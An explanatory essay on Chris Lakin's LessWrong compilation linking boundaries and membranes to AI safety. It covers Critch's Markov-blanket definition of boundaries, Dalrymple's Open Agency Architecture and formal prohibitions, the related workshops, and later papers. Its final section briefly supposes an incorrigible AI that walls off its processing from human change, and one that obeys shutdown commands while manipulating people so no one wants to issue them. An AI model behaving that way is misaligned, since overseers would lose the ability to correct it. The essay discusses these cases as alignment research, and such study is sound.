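# Chris Lakin's compilation on boundaries, membranes and AI safety

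## What does the compilation collect, and what does it mean by a boundary?

Research on AI safety looks for ways to build powerful AI systems that do not harm people. Living things keep their insides apart from their surroundings, as a cell does with its membrane, and some researchers ask whether an AI could be safe because it leaves such separations intact. Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* is a guide to their writing. Lakin posted it on 3 May 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers publish informal work. He set out to list every post he could find that meaningfully linked boundaries or membranes to AI safety.

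David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad and later led a British government-funded programme on AI safety, wrote in January 2023 that his favourite target for AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". He thought this far less ambitious than pursuing human values, which somebody would have to work out. He also thought it less "anti-natural or buck-passing" than corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. A corrigible AI leaves whoever controls it to decide what it should do. Lakin put the comment near the top of the compilation.

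Most of the rest is excerpts, sorted by author. Dalrymple is followed by Andrew Critch, the mathematician whose 2022 posts started the discussion, then Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of agents, and Mark Miller, a computer security researcher at the Foresight Institute. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, appears under a heading for others interested in the topic. Lakin kept adding to the post for almost nine months. In May 2023 he linked his own post on how Dalrymple would turn boundaries into a bare-bones morality, in August a list by Dalrymple of the core problems of AI safety, and in December the announcement of a workshop. The last dated update, on 28 January 2024, points to a comment in which Dalrymple discusses specific examples of boundary violations.

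### A separation, not a rule

Lakin takes the definition of a boundary from Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (March 2023), an essay about the norms that civilisations might share even if no signal could ever pass between them. Critch defines a boundary as "the approximate causal separation of regions in some kind of physical space", or in an abstract space such as cyberspace. Two regions are causally separate to the extent that events in one have little effect on events in the other.

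Critch's examples range in scale from a cell membrane, which separates the inside of a cell from the outside, to a national border. Skin separates the inside of a person's body from the outside. A fence around a family's yard separates their shared home from the neighbours, though noise and smells still cross it, which is one reason the definition needs the word "approximate". A firewall separates a network's local machines and their users from the rest of the internet. Critch also counts the separation between two social groups that have long stopped dealing with each other, even when there is nothing physical between them.

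Lakin also divides an agent's boundary into what only the agent can observe, such as its own experience, and what only the agent can control, such as its own actions. He compares the two to read and write permissions on a computer.

Critch distinguishes boundaries from social norms. He compares the norm that you should get my consent before entering my home with the norm that you should look up each season's fashions and copy them. If people dropped the first norm, the walls of the house would still separate its inside from the street. The fashion norm is not based on any comparable separation, and Critch claims that this is why many people find it shallower, though he puts off arguing the point. He uses "respecting a boundary" to mean approaching it only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. Researchers often try to limit the damage an AI does by telling it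 to minimise side effects. Writing in August 2022 about his plans for the company Encultured AI, Critch said he believed they could often be more specific, because a boundary marks out the part of the world where a living system functions.

A later reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* found it somewhat plausible, but far from clear, that boundaries deserve the central place Critch gives them among norms. The reviewer noted that Critch had so far produced little compelling mathematics to support this view.

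The everyday meaning of "boundaries" also causes confusion. Someone who says "you yelled at me and that crosses my boundaries" is stating a preference about how other people should behave, and Lakin wanted to exclude that sense. By his own account, the confusion held back his understanding of the idea for a month. *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* (2023), posted later in May, proposes using "membrane" instead. Lakin also objects that "boundary" covers inert lines, such as the line between two similar concepts, which exists only in the mind of whoever draws it. A membrane, as he uses the word, is a boundary that a living system or agent itself maintains. For example, a bacterium maintains its membrane and an army defends a territory, and if they stop, the system inside is in danger.

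The discussion under that post includes an argument that declaring a boundary isn't enough to have one. If it were, someone could declare a boundary around you and shoot anyone they disliked who tried to talk to you. But claiming authority over you doesn't give them that authority, and you would probably fight back.

Critch had considered calling his own series "membranes" but decided against it. He wanted a word for living systems that may not count as agents, such as a country whose government is internally divided, and he liked the social overtones that bothered Lakin. In a reply to the post, he said he hoped to replace the idea that social norms *are* boundaries with the idea that they are often about when and how to cross one.

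Lakin and Critch differ partly in their taste in words, but also in what they would include. Lakin admitted that he could not find the membrane in "work/life balance", one of Critch's later examples. A national border passes Lakin's test if soldiers defend it, but not if it is only a line on a map. Fences and firewalls are also hard to classify, because they don't repair themselves, although the people behind them may repair them. So an AI that protected only membranes might protect less than one that respected everything on Critch's list. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, the index page he maintains for posts on the subject, keeps both words and repeats Critch's warning about arbitrary constraints.

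### The gap in game theory

The discussion began as a complaint about economics more than about AI. Critch's *«Boundaries» Sequence* (2022) was meant to start with an idea missing from the foundations of game theory, then cover problems in how effective altruists argue, gaps in approaches to AI alignment, and finally existential risk. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.) The LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) released an audio reading of the first post on 28 July 2022. In that post, Critch claims that boundaries are missing from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory, and that they might help to specify how several rational agents should behave towards one another.

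A standard bargaining problem shows what could be missing. Two parties choose among deals that give them utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂. The theory also needs a disagreement point (*d*₁, *d*₂), the utilities they get if the talks fail. John Nash's solution then picks the deal that maximizes the product (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units, each values every unit equally, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The solution is 50 each. Now suppose the first party can respond to a failure by destroying 40 units' worth of the other's property without losing anything itself. If this is the outcome when there is no deal, the disagreement point becomes (0, −40). The first party's share *x* then maximises *x*(140 − *x*), so it gets 70 and the other party gets 30.

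The parties' preferences over the 100 units don't determine which disagreement point is right. A concept of boundaries offers a candidate, in which no deal means that each side keeps out of what belongs to the other and the split goes back to 50 each. A strong party may still carry out the threat, but the negotiation has a starting point that depends on something besides strength. Only a theory that specifies where one party stops and the other begins can use this starting point. A utility function only ranks outcomes, so it can't represent that information.

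Jan Kulveit, who co-founded a research group on the alignment of complex systems, liked the post but objected to its account of what was already known. Critch had written that most formal descriptions of living rational agents overlook the fact that living systems require and maintain boundaries. Kulveit replied that this ignored a good deal of academic work. He cited dozens of papers, perhaps hundreds, by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues on why boundaries matter to living systems, and the whole field of autopoiesis, the study of how organisms continually produce themselves. He agreed that the idea is less common among people who think mainly in utility functions, including most economists and game theorists.

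Critch accepted the references but replied that his title referred to a concept missing from utility theory, not one "missing from the mind of all of humanity". This is a fair defence of the title but a weaker one of the sentence Kulveit objected to, which covered formal work on living agents in general, except for a few recent pockets of research. This leaves a proposal to bring a known idea from biology into a field that had made little use of it.

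### Five people, several purposes

The people in the compilation do not all want the same thing from boundaries. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a February 2024 dialogue between Lakin and Dalrymple (2024), Dalrymple said his ultimate goal was to formalise injunctions against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy or, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation.

Garrabrant (2022), in *Boundaries vs Frames*, approaches boundaries from decision theory. He regards drawing a boundary as dividing the world into yourself and your environment, which you must do before you can think of the world as depending on your actions. Miller approaches boundaries from computer security. Allison Duettmann (2023), in *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, describes the view, which she shares with Miller and Christine Peterson, that alignment is a problem of secure cooperation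 between people and AI systems.

| Contributor | What he wants from the idea | Which boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Critch | A concept more basic than preferences, as the footing for relations between people and AI | Those of living systems at any scale, from cells to states |
| Dalrymple | Formal prohibitions for an AI to obey | Chiefly those around humans; to some degree those of animals and plants, and maybe institutions |
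| Garrabrant | A way to divide the world into agent and environment, without assuming a clock | Those of any agent, including ones made of information, such as memes and algorithms |
| Miller | Cooperation in which each party gets only the access a task needs | Those between people, between programs, and between people and AI systems |
| Wentworth | An understanding of how agents work and why they have parts | Those between modules in organisms, neural networks and other complex systems |

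The differences in the last column matter in practice. Dalrymple probably does not need a theory that covers memes, and a theory that covers them might still not let an AI identify a person's boundary. He told Lakin that Critch's full vision, in which agents follow protocols for opening their boundaries to one another, would be strictly better than his own if it worked out, but that he did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

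Wentworth's entry consists mainly of questions, which Lakin copied from a longer list of open problems. Wentworth thinks that questions about how agents work are the main barrier to useful progress on alignment, and that understanding anything agent-like requires understanding boundaries first. He pairs boundaries with modularity. A system is modular when there is a lot of interaction within each part and little between parts.

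He asks whether modules appear by default in complex systems or only under optimisation pressure, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network. He also asks why biological systems are so modular, whether the reason applies to agents outside biology, and how modular trained neural networks are at all. He would like to know how much it takes to create or maintain a boundary, which might be measured in optimisation or in negentropy, roughly the amount of order that a system has to take in. Another question is whether anyone can describe in general terms how selection shapes the channels that carry material and information across boundaries. All of these raise the question of which mathematical language to use.

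A commenter on the compilation answered the question about defaults by writing that Dalton Sakthivadivel had shown that boundaries, understood as sparse couplings, are ubiquitous in high-dimensional systems. This would be mixed news for AI safety, because boundaries would be easy to find, but finding one would be little evidence that it surrounds a person or anything else that matters. A sparse coupling also doesn't have to maintain itself, whereas Lakin's membranes do. Another comment, relevant to the choice of language, suggests that different theories usually pick out nearly the same boundaries. If so, Wentworth's question about mathematics may be less pressing than it looks.

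Lakin seldom takes sides in the compilation. He reports Miller's view, as he understands it, that the danger comes from gross imbalances of power and has little to do with AI as such. He also reports Dalrymple's plan to keep superintelligent capabilities in a box, but does not ask how well the two fit together. Doubts about the whole approach are mostly in the comments, where Lakin mentions in passing that Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, might consider boundaries arbitrary. The post is useful for finding out who wrote what, but readers need the originals to judge whether the claims are right.

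Lakin suspected that more of Garrabrant's work was relevant but had not looked into it, and he ended with a list of topics still to examine. One is corrigibility, with a note that boundaries may be a clearer way to think about whatever that word refers to. Another is natural abstractions, Wentworth's idea that very different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. The list also includes Markov blankets, the statistical tool that Critch had already used to build his formal definition in October 2022 and that Dalrymple hoped to use to write his prohibitions.

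## Can a boundary be defined mathematically?

Most of the mathematical discussion starts from a definition in Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). It defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its interior, the viscera, from everything else. The boundary has a passive part, which carries influence inward, and an active part, which carries it outward. The boundary and viscera must also together make decisions that maintain this arrangement, which rules out things like a sealed jar.

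### Four parts and four missing arrows

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which each state depends only on the one before it. A state *W* describes the whole world in full detail. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, so once you fix a starting distribution, every history of the world has a probability. Critch knows that this leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but he doesn't think this makes the idea useless.

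He then splits the state into four variables: the environment *E*, the active boundary *A*, the passive boundary *P* and the viscera *V*. Every detail that matters goes into exactly one of them. When someone reaches for a cup, the cup belongs to *E*, the signals at their eyes to *P*, their thinking to *V* and the movement of their hand to *A*. The variables don't have to be separate regions of space.

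Arrows run from each variable at one time step to the variables it can affect at the next. A perfect boundary has no arrows from *E* to *V* or *A*, and none from *V* to *E* or *P*. So the world can affect the viscera only through perceptions, and the viscera can affect the world only through actions.

Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how much. Mutual information, written Mut, is the number of bits you learn about one variable by observing another. He uses the conditional version, which counts only what you learn beyond what you already knew (the variables after the vertical bar):

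Infiltration = Agg over *t* of Mut( (*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁) ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ )

Exfiltration = Agg over *t* of Mut( (*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁) ; *V*ₜ | *E*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ )

Agg combines the time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. The first line defines infiltration. Suppose you already know a person's viscera, or internal state, and their actions and perceptions at time *t*. Infiltration is how much better you could predict their next internal state and action if you could also see the environment. With a perfect boundary, seeing the environment wouldn't help, because anything that could affect them at the next step has already reached their senses.

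### A world with one bit in each part

The measure is easier to judge with a toy example in which *E* is a fresh toss of a fair coin at every step. *P* copies the previous *E*, *V* copies the previous *P*, and *A* copies the previous *V*. The cases in the table differ only in how a value gets into the viscera.

| How *V* gets its next value | Infiltration per step |
|---|---|
| It copies *P* | 0 bits |
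| The environment writes the current *E* into *V* every time | 1 bit |
| The environment does this one time in ten, at random | about 0.052 bits |
| It copies *P*, but *P* holds a false report of *E* | 0 bits |

The occasional intrusion measures about 0.052 bits, roughly half the 0.1 bits you might expect. Whoever computes the measure can't see which steps the environment interfered with, and half the time the environment writes the value *V* would have copied from *P* anyway. In 5% of steps *V* differs from *P*, which reveals *E* completely. In the other 95% they match, which is only weak evidence about *E*. The exact figure is *H*(0.05) − ½*H*(0.1), or 0.286 − 0.234, where *H* is the entropy of a biased coin.

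The choice of Agg also matters. If the environment writes to *V* once in 1,000 steps, at a time fixed in advance, the average is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. A stabbing is also a single event, so an average could make it look negligible. In the last row, the environment deceives the system and still scores zero, because the deception comes in through perception. This is a serious gap if the aim is to protect people from manipulation.

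To describe something that acts, Critch adds a decision rule, a function that takes the current *V*, *A* and *P* and gives probabilities for the next *V* and *A* without using *E*. He then measures how badly the rule describes what the system really does. One option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from predicting with the rule instead of the true probabilities. Under this measure, infiltration equals the error of the best possible rule. When the environment intrudes one time in ten, any rule that ignores it has an error of at least 0.052 bits per step.

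If a rule keeps fitting for some period, then little got into the system and the system's own choices didn't make the rule fail. The rule's error doesn't depend on whether the decisions are good. A moth circling a candle may follow its rule perfectly, and the rule fails only when the moth burns. A rule can also include opening the boundary. When two paramecia exchange DNA, each following its own rule, Critch sees a crossing but no violation. A situation rule is the counterpart for the environment, and describes how the environment behaves without reference to *V*. While it holds, the system has a niche.

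Critch's diagram is nearly identical to one in a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston, which he discovered after his second draft. The systems in the book minimise free energy, which is roughly how surprising their perceptions are. Critch considers this a crucial mistake. He argues that many organisms settle for outcomes that are good enough, and that organisms are more likely to persist because they keep themselves working as decision-makers than because they avoid surprise.

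Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, are another closely related idea. A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell holds the resulting world. It has no time steps and nothing between the agent and the environment. Critch's model extends the idea over time and splits the agent into viscera and boundary. Garrabrant praised the result in a comment and said it had shown him how much it matters that influence has a direction. But he doubted that a boundary divides cleanly into *A* and *P*, because both sides, or neither, might control some part of it. Critch proposed to settle such cases with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit. Garrabrant also disliked the model's use of time steps. He thinks time and boundaries are both mostly about which events make others independent,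 so a definition of boundaries has to be especially careful about time.

### The grasshopper

Critch calls his boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket" for short. A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside statistically independent of the outside. In November 2023 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets can't mark out agents.

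A Markov blanket has trouble picking out something that moves in response to what it senses, as almost anything we would call an agent does. Suppose the variables in your model are the physical properties of small regions of space at particular times, and a grasshopper is about to jump left or right depending on what it senses. You have to choose the blanket before you know which way it will jump, because a blanket is defined by the model's probabilities, not by what actually happens. Enclosing both possible paths also encloses empty air, while enclosing only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be leaves it out once it jumps. You could add a variable that follows the grasshopper wherever it goes, but you would have to identify the grasshopper first, which is what the blanket was supposed to do.

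Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow, because a blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and the outside independent, including one computed from the whole physical state, and not just a set of nodes cut out of a graph. Demski gave the examples of the temperature of the skin and the light falling on it, which stay with the animal when it jumps. Demski conceded that he had needlessly assumed that blankets must fit neatly onto a causal model, and he added a qualification to the title of his post.

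They still disagreed about how much of the argument was left. Wentworth, giving the objection he had expected from Demski, said that if we knew which function of the variables formed the blanket, we would presumably already know where the agent was. Demski didn't see why, since you can know that skin temperature and lighting make up a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

Critch's definition partly avoids the original argument because his four variables are functions of the whole world state. But it is more vulnerable to a problem that follows from Wentworth's reply. Demski reported that Eisenstat was only somewhat satisfied, and guessed that the more general blankets lose their causal properties. Critch needs those properties, because without causal arrows he can't tell perceptions from actions. In a model made of small regions, the arrows come from physics. It is much less clear which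 arrows belong to "skin temperature, wherever the skin is", or what it would mean to set that variable from outside without changing anything else. One commenter suggested using causal abstraction, the study of when an intervention in a coarse model matches an intervention in the detailed model beneath it. This seems like the right place to look, but the commenter didn't work out a definition.

### Which histories should count?

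A LessWrong user called Dalcy raised a different problem in 2024, after considering how to apply Critch's measure to Lenia, a simulation in which blob-like patterns called gliders move around and interact. Infiltration depends on a probability distribution over histories of the world, which somebody has to choose. If the world contains a single glider in empty space, many arbitrary ways of dividing it up will have low infiltration because so little happens. If there are also bullets and other gliders, a low score is better evidence of a real boundary. The difficulty is deciding which dangers to include in the distribution and how likely to make them.

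Mutual information only detects influence that varies. When the environment writes directly into *V* at every step in the one-bit world, infiltration is 1 bit with a fair coin. If the coin lands heads 99% of the time, infiltration falls to about 0.08 bits. If it always lands heads, infiltration is zero, even though the environment still controls *V* completely.

Dalcy concluded that the distribution should come from stable mechanisms in the world, and that boundaries should ultimately be defined by interventions. In the example, you would hold *P* fixed, set *E* to heads and then to tails, and see whether *V* changes. Dalcy modeled this approach on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would change how it chooses its actions when those actions had different effects.

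The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but slips the wrong way on ice a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%, so choosing right wins the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse changes its choice. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. An algorithm uses experiments like these to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

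This is a test for agency, which isn't quite the same as finding a boundary. A thermostat fails it, since it would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but a thermostat together with the process that designed it passes. So the agent may be larger than the object being tested. Kenton and colleagues also assume that someone has already chosen the variables and can measure and set each one, which leaves most of the grasshopper problem unsolved. The direct way to find out whether something can bypass a person's senses is to try it, but that would be the kind of violation the boundary is supposed to prevent. Such experiments are easy to run and harmless in a simulation.

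### Two workshops

Lakin organised the first workshop on boundaries with Evan Miyazono, the founder of Atlas Computing, an organisation that grew out of Dalrymple's plans for safe AI. *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety* (Lakin, 2023) invited people from computer security, active inference and other fields that distinguish agents from their environment. The workshop aimed to pick promising research directions and practical projects. Its questions included how to replace the physical time in Critch's definition with logical time, an ordering by what depends on what, and how to define a boundary protocol, which would set the conditions for exceptions to a general ban on violations.

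Lakin lists Dalrymple, Critch, Garrabrant, Duettmann, Demski and the neuroscientist Jeff Beck among the thirteen people who attended the workshop on 10–12 February 2024. The Foresight Institute, Blake Borgeson and the Long-Term Future Fund supported it. Lakin (2023) had also sought $40,000 to pay four people for a month each, so that projects could begin straight after the workshop. The blogger Scott Alexander granted that sum in February, but by then Dalrymple had asked for a second, larger workshop, which Lakin expected to cost about $75,000. The grant went towards the second workshop, and Lakin gave the remaining $10,000 or so to three researchers, including Thomas Cederborg for work on definitions of autonomy and boundaries that don't rely on ordinary causation.

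The second workshop, held in Berkeley in April 2024, was meant to produce mathematics. By Miyazono's rough estimate, 40% of the participants came from applied category theory, which studies how structures fit together, and 40% from artificial life. Dalrymple couldn't attend. On the second morning Nathaniel Virgo, an artificial life researcher, gave a talk on control theory, and the group liked it so much that they focused the rest of the workshop on related ideas. Several participants wrote up their work, including Martin Biehl, who tried to generalise a classic law about how varied a controller's responses must be.

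Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) explains why progress was slow. When a small group listed the key words and symbols from Virgo's talk, they discovered that each of them had been translating these into different mathematics. The post describes negotiating over the meaning of "system" and "dynamics" instead of having the intended argument about "boundary" and "boundary violation". It proposes a shared vocabulary from category theory, in which every system has an interface and people build larger systems by connecting interfaces. But it leaves "state space", "time" and "part of the system" to be defined later, and Critch's definition begins with all three.

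Miyazono noticed that people were using one word for both the edge of an agent's body and the range of conditions in which the agent does well. He also became interested in how someone who specifies a boundary violation in one scientific model could be confident of identifying the same violation in another. He thought an answer could be very useful to Dalrymple's programme, but warned that this work might diverge significantly from Critch's four-variable formulation.

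### What newer methods can find

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues have since published a paper on the subject of Virgo's talk, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). They describe an agent and its environment as two coupled machines, and choose a "good set" of states, such as those in which a room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of states that the coupled machines never leave once they are in it. By the theorem, an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals arrive, though the beliefs may be trivial.

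The theorem can't locate an agent, because the observer has already decided where the agent stops and the environment starts. The definition treats the two machines alike, apart from a modelling choice about the order of events, so you could call the room the regulator and the thermostat its environment. The good set is also Miyazono's second kind of boundary, a range of acceptable conditions.

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), Beck and Ramstead present an algorithm that searches for boundaries, including ones that move. It labels each small element of a system at each moment as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment. Labels can change over time, but no element can pass from the inside to the environment without first being part of the boundary. Even a single particle at a single instant has a Markov blanket, so there are far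 too many blankets to choose from. The algorithm therefore favours the labelling that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves.

On a simulated burning fuse, the algorithm usually labelled the flame as the object and followed it, even though the burning material kept changing. So a blanket can follow something that moves, which addresses the difficulty with the grasshopper. Other results are harder to interpret. In Newton's cradle, the toy with a row of hanging balls, the algorithm most often picked out whichever balls were moving. In the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system in which a single point switches between two loops, it labelled the point as the object on one loop and as the environment on the other. In a simulated cell, it found five objects, but two were the membrane and two were the nucleus, each at different stages.

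Beck and Ramstead say that their version is unreliable for prediction, because it assumes linear dynamics and treats changes of label as independent of what the objects are doing. They claim only that good labels help to predict and compress the data, not that the labelled objects have any deeper significance. An AI that had to protect people would need to know which of these objects were people, and whether each was the same person as before.

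An October 2026 test, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026), gives another reason for caution. Pearson simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete and die. Friston holds that things which interact only over short distances should have Markov blankets, so the spots look like good candidates. Across about 96,000 observations, the dependence between the concentration in a spot's core and the concentration just outside the spot was 0.075 nats (about 0.11 bits). If the spot's edge is a blanket, this dependence should nearly vanish once you know the state of the edge.

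When Pearson took the flow of chemicals across the edge as that state, the dependence rose to 0.130 nats. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, and if you know the difference between two numbers, learning one gives you the other. When he used the concentration at the edge instead, the dependence fell only to 0.061 nats. Using a band of the surroundings about as wide as the spot's radius made the spot almost independent of everything beyond the band.

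The failure of the thin edge doesn't refute Critch's definition, because Pearson compares the inside and outside at a single instant, whereas Critch asks what the environment adds to a prediction of the next step. The control experiment is more worrying for anyone hoping to find living things by looking for statistical separation. Pearson drew circles of the same size where there was no spot. Bands around these empty circles also screened them off, and could be thinner than the bands around the spots.

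## How would respecting boundaries make AI safer?

Even if researchers could locate every person's boundary, they would still have to decide how an AI should treat those boundaries. Dalrymple, Critch and Miller each give a different answer.

### Prohibitions that a computer can check

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), Dalrymple proposes a way to build an AI that helps people get through the "acute risk period", when AI is most likely to cause a catastrophe, without adding worse risks of its own. His design separates three jobs that a single trained system might otherwise do together: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. The name comes from Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which argues that people should give consequential tasks to open agencies, not to opaque, unitary agents.

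People would first work with AI systems to write a world-model, a formal description of how the relevant parts of the world change. Other AI systems, called elicitors, would help people state their requirements in the same formal language. Some elicitors would also look for situations that meet every requirement but that people would still hate. Another AI would then train inside the world-model to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Before anyone could use the policy, a program would have to prove that the policy meets the requirements. AI could speed up the search for a proof but couldn't make a wrong proof pass. Finally, human representatives would decide whether to deploy the policy.

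The world-model is a set of competing models, and a policy has to be acceptable under all of them. Suppose the chance of some disaster must not exceed 1 in 10,000, and three models give chances of 1 in 50,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 500. The policy fails because of the third model, however unlikely experts think that model is. The policy would have passed if the three chances had been averaged with a weight of 1% on the third model.

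*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, calls building the world-model one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, though Dalrymple expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie thought the major AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. They also noted that the best verification methods could handle neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but that checks on AI agents still worked only in simple environments.

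### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

The plan assumes that people can write a good enough world-model and still understand it, that computers can check policies against it, and that it is possible to train capable AI systems that stop after a set time. The fourth assumption, the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, involves boundaries ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions).

Take a finite stretch of history in the world-model and call it τ. The hypothesis is that there is a set of features *f*₁(τ), …, *f*ₙ(τ) which people can understand, whose values are never above zero, and which meet two conditions:

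- If all the features are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
- It is feasible, with high probability, to bring all of them to 0 using technologies within the reach of science.

The second condition excludes useless answers. A ban on affecting anyone in any way might keep people safe from an AI, but the AI could obey it only by doing nothing. Dalrymple adds the qualification that, during an initial period when the AI builds infrastructure on a planetary scale, only the difference its own actions make to the features would count.

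Dalrymple was optimistic about the hypothesis largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's work on boundaries. According to Kolly and Segerie, he would write most of the requirements as prohibitions on violating Markov blankets. A simple way to do this would be to give each person a feature equal to minus their infiltration, which is the information that reaches their insides without passing through their perceptions. Stabbing someone would push the feature below zero, and leaving them alone would keep it at zero. Lying to them would also keep it at zero, because a lie passes through their perceptions, so other features would be needed too.

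Dalrymple is looking for a property *Q* that fits between two others:

everything that humanity's considered values would endorse ⇒ *Q* ⇒ don't kill everyone

He uses "considered values" to mean what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A world that lived up to all those values would satisfy *Q*, and a world that satisfied *Q* would at least not kill everyone. Many different conditions could serve as *Q*, because keeping some people alive requires much less than living up to all those values. Dalrymple compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which you can be confident of doing if you keep the sound below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music.

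The comparison works because a lot is known about what damages hearing. For existential safety, nobody has an equivalent of the 80 decibels, and the hypothesis is only that one exists. It is also unclear how long the prohibitions would have to last. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple was optimistic about requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. But in his own post, Dalrymple suggests that the founders might let the top-level policy run for "some number of decades".

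### What the prohibitions leave out

Dalrymple accepts that boundaries would not cover everything people need. In a passage quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he says that the plan probably couldn't stop people dying of cancer. Cancer develops inside a person's Markov blanket, so treating it would conflict with preserving the boundary. The plan could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, because those come from outside.

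Respecting boundaries would also leave air and water unprotected, because they aren't inside anyone's boundary until someone breathes or drinks them. An AI could use up a region's fresh water without piercing anybody's skin. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin suggested that clean air, clean water and a manageably small number of other things would need separate goals, and Dalrymple agreed. Dalrymple's 2022 post had already included a minimum of good things in *Q*, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living, so the prohibitions were never purely about boundaries. How much simpler they are than human values depends partly on how many of these additional goals are needed.

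Dalrymple aims to prevent harm, disrespect for autonomy and exclusion from cooperation, three categories based on a division in the philosopher Garrett Cullity's *Concern, Respect, & Cooperation*. Boundaries fairly clearly help with the first two, since an AI that stays out of your body and leaves your choices to you avoids many harms and much disrespect. Lakin didn't see how they would help with the third and asked for an example.

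Dalrymple suggested that an AI could use boundaries to find the humans in its world-model and then define a cooperative game with those humans as players. This could matter if the AI understood what goes on inside people so well that it would otherwise treat them like computer-controlled characters in a video game. Dalrymple said he hadn't thought much about this direction. It is the most ambitious of his aims, because here the boundary only identifies the players, and something else has to determine what they are owed.

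Earlier, in August 2022, he had proposed a "night watchman" that might follow the acute risk period. This single dominant AI would guarantee its citizens basic security and do nothing more. People could then have their own AIs, because the watchman would stop those AIs from going to war. It would be scored on the worst result for any citizen, counting both boundary violations and shortfalls in basic access to natural resources, and the best possible score would be 0.

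Using the worst result instead of a total can change which option the watchman chooses. Suppose one option leaves a thousand people with a violation of −1 each, and another leaves a single person with −100. A total favours the second option (−100 against −1,000), but the watchman would choose the first (−1 against −100). Oddly, though, if one citizen is already at −100 and nothing can be done about it, the watchman could impose −99 on everybody else without lowering its score.

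Dalrymple acknowledged that a single failure of the watchman could be fatal. Lakin disagreed with giving an AI the job of minimising violations at all. Eric Neyman also used the term in the title of his 2025 post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Lakin commented on the post that July and linked to his dialogue with Dalrymple.

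### Boundaries before preferences

Critch's claims are broader. In December 2022 he discussed eight problems in AI alignment and deliberately avoided saying that people prefer to have some boundary respected. He thinks boundaries are more fundamental than preferences, mainly because different observers can often detect the same boundary by counting bits of mutual information, while they have to infer a preference from behaviour.

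A commenter objected that preferences exist in the world like anything else and can be fully visible. For example, you might read a program's preferences in its source code. But the same commenter added that preferences are usually hidden, especially in humans, and that a hidden preference is probably inside some boundary, in which case the boundary is easier to detect and verify than the preference.

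This is a good argument for looking for boundaries first, but it doesn't show that they are more fundamental, because how easy something is to find depends on the observer. Beck and Ramstead's results on the simulated cell also showed that boundaries are harder to find than Critch suggests.

Critch uses boundaries to define corrigibility. He calls an AI incorrigible if it defends the boundary around its own processing too well for people to get through and change anything. A corrigible AI opens that boundary, which he compares to asking a stubborn person to "open up". Solving corrigibility would then mean working out how and when the AI should open its boundary.

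Humans also have a boundary for the AI to respect. In another passage in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Critch says the AI must not meddle with people's perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that makes them less able to decide whether to correct it. This improves on defining corrigibility as obedience to a shutdown command, because an AI could obey every such command and still make sure that nobody ever wanted to give one. But the hard part is still the "how and when" of opening the AI's own boundary. A thief could correct an AI that opened its boundary to anybody, and the theory doesn't yet include a way to decide who should be let in.

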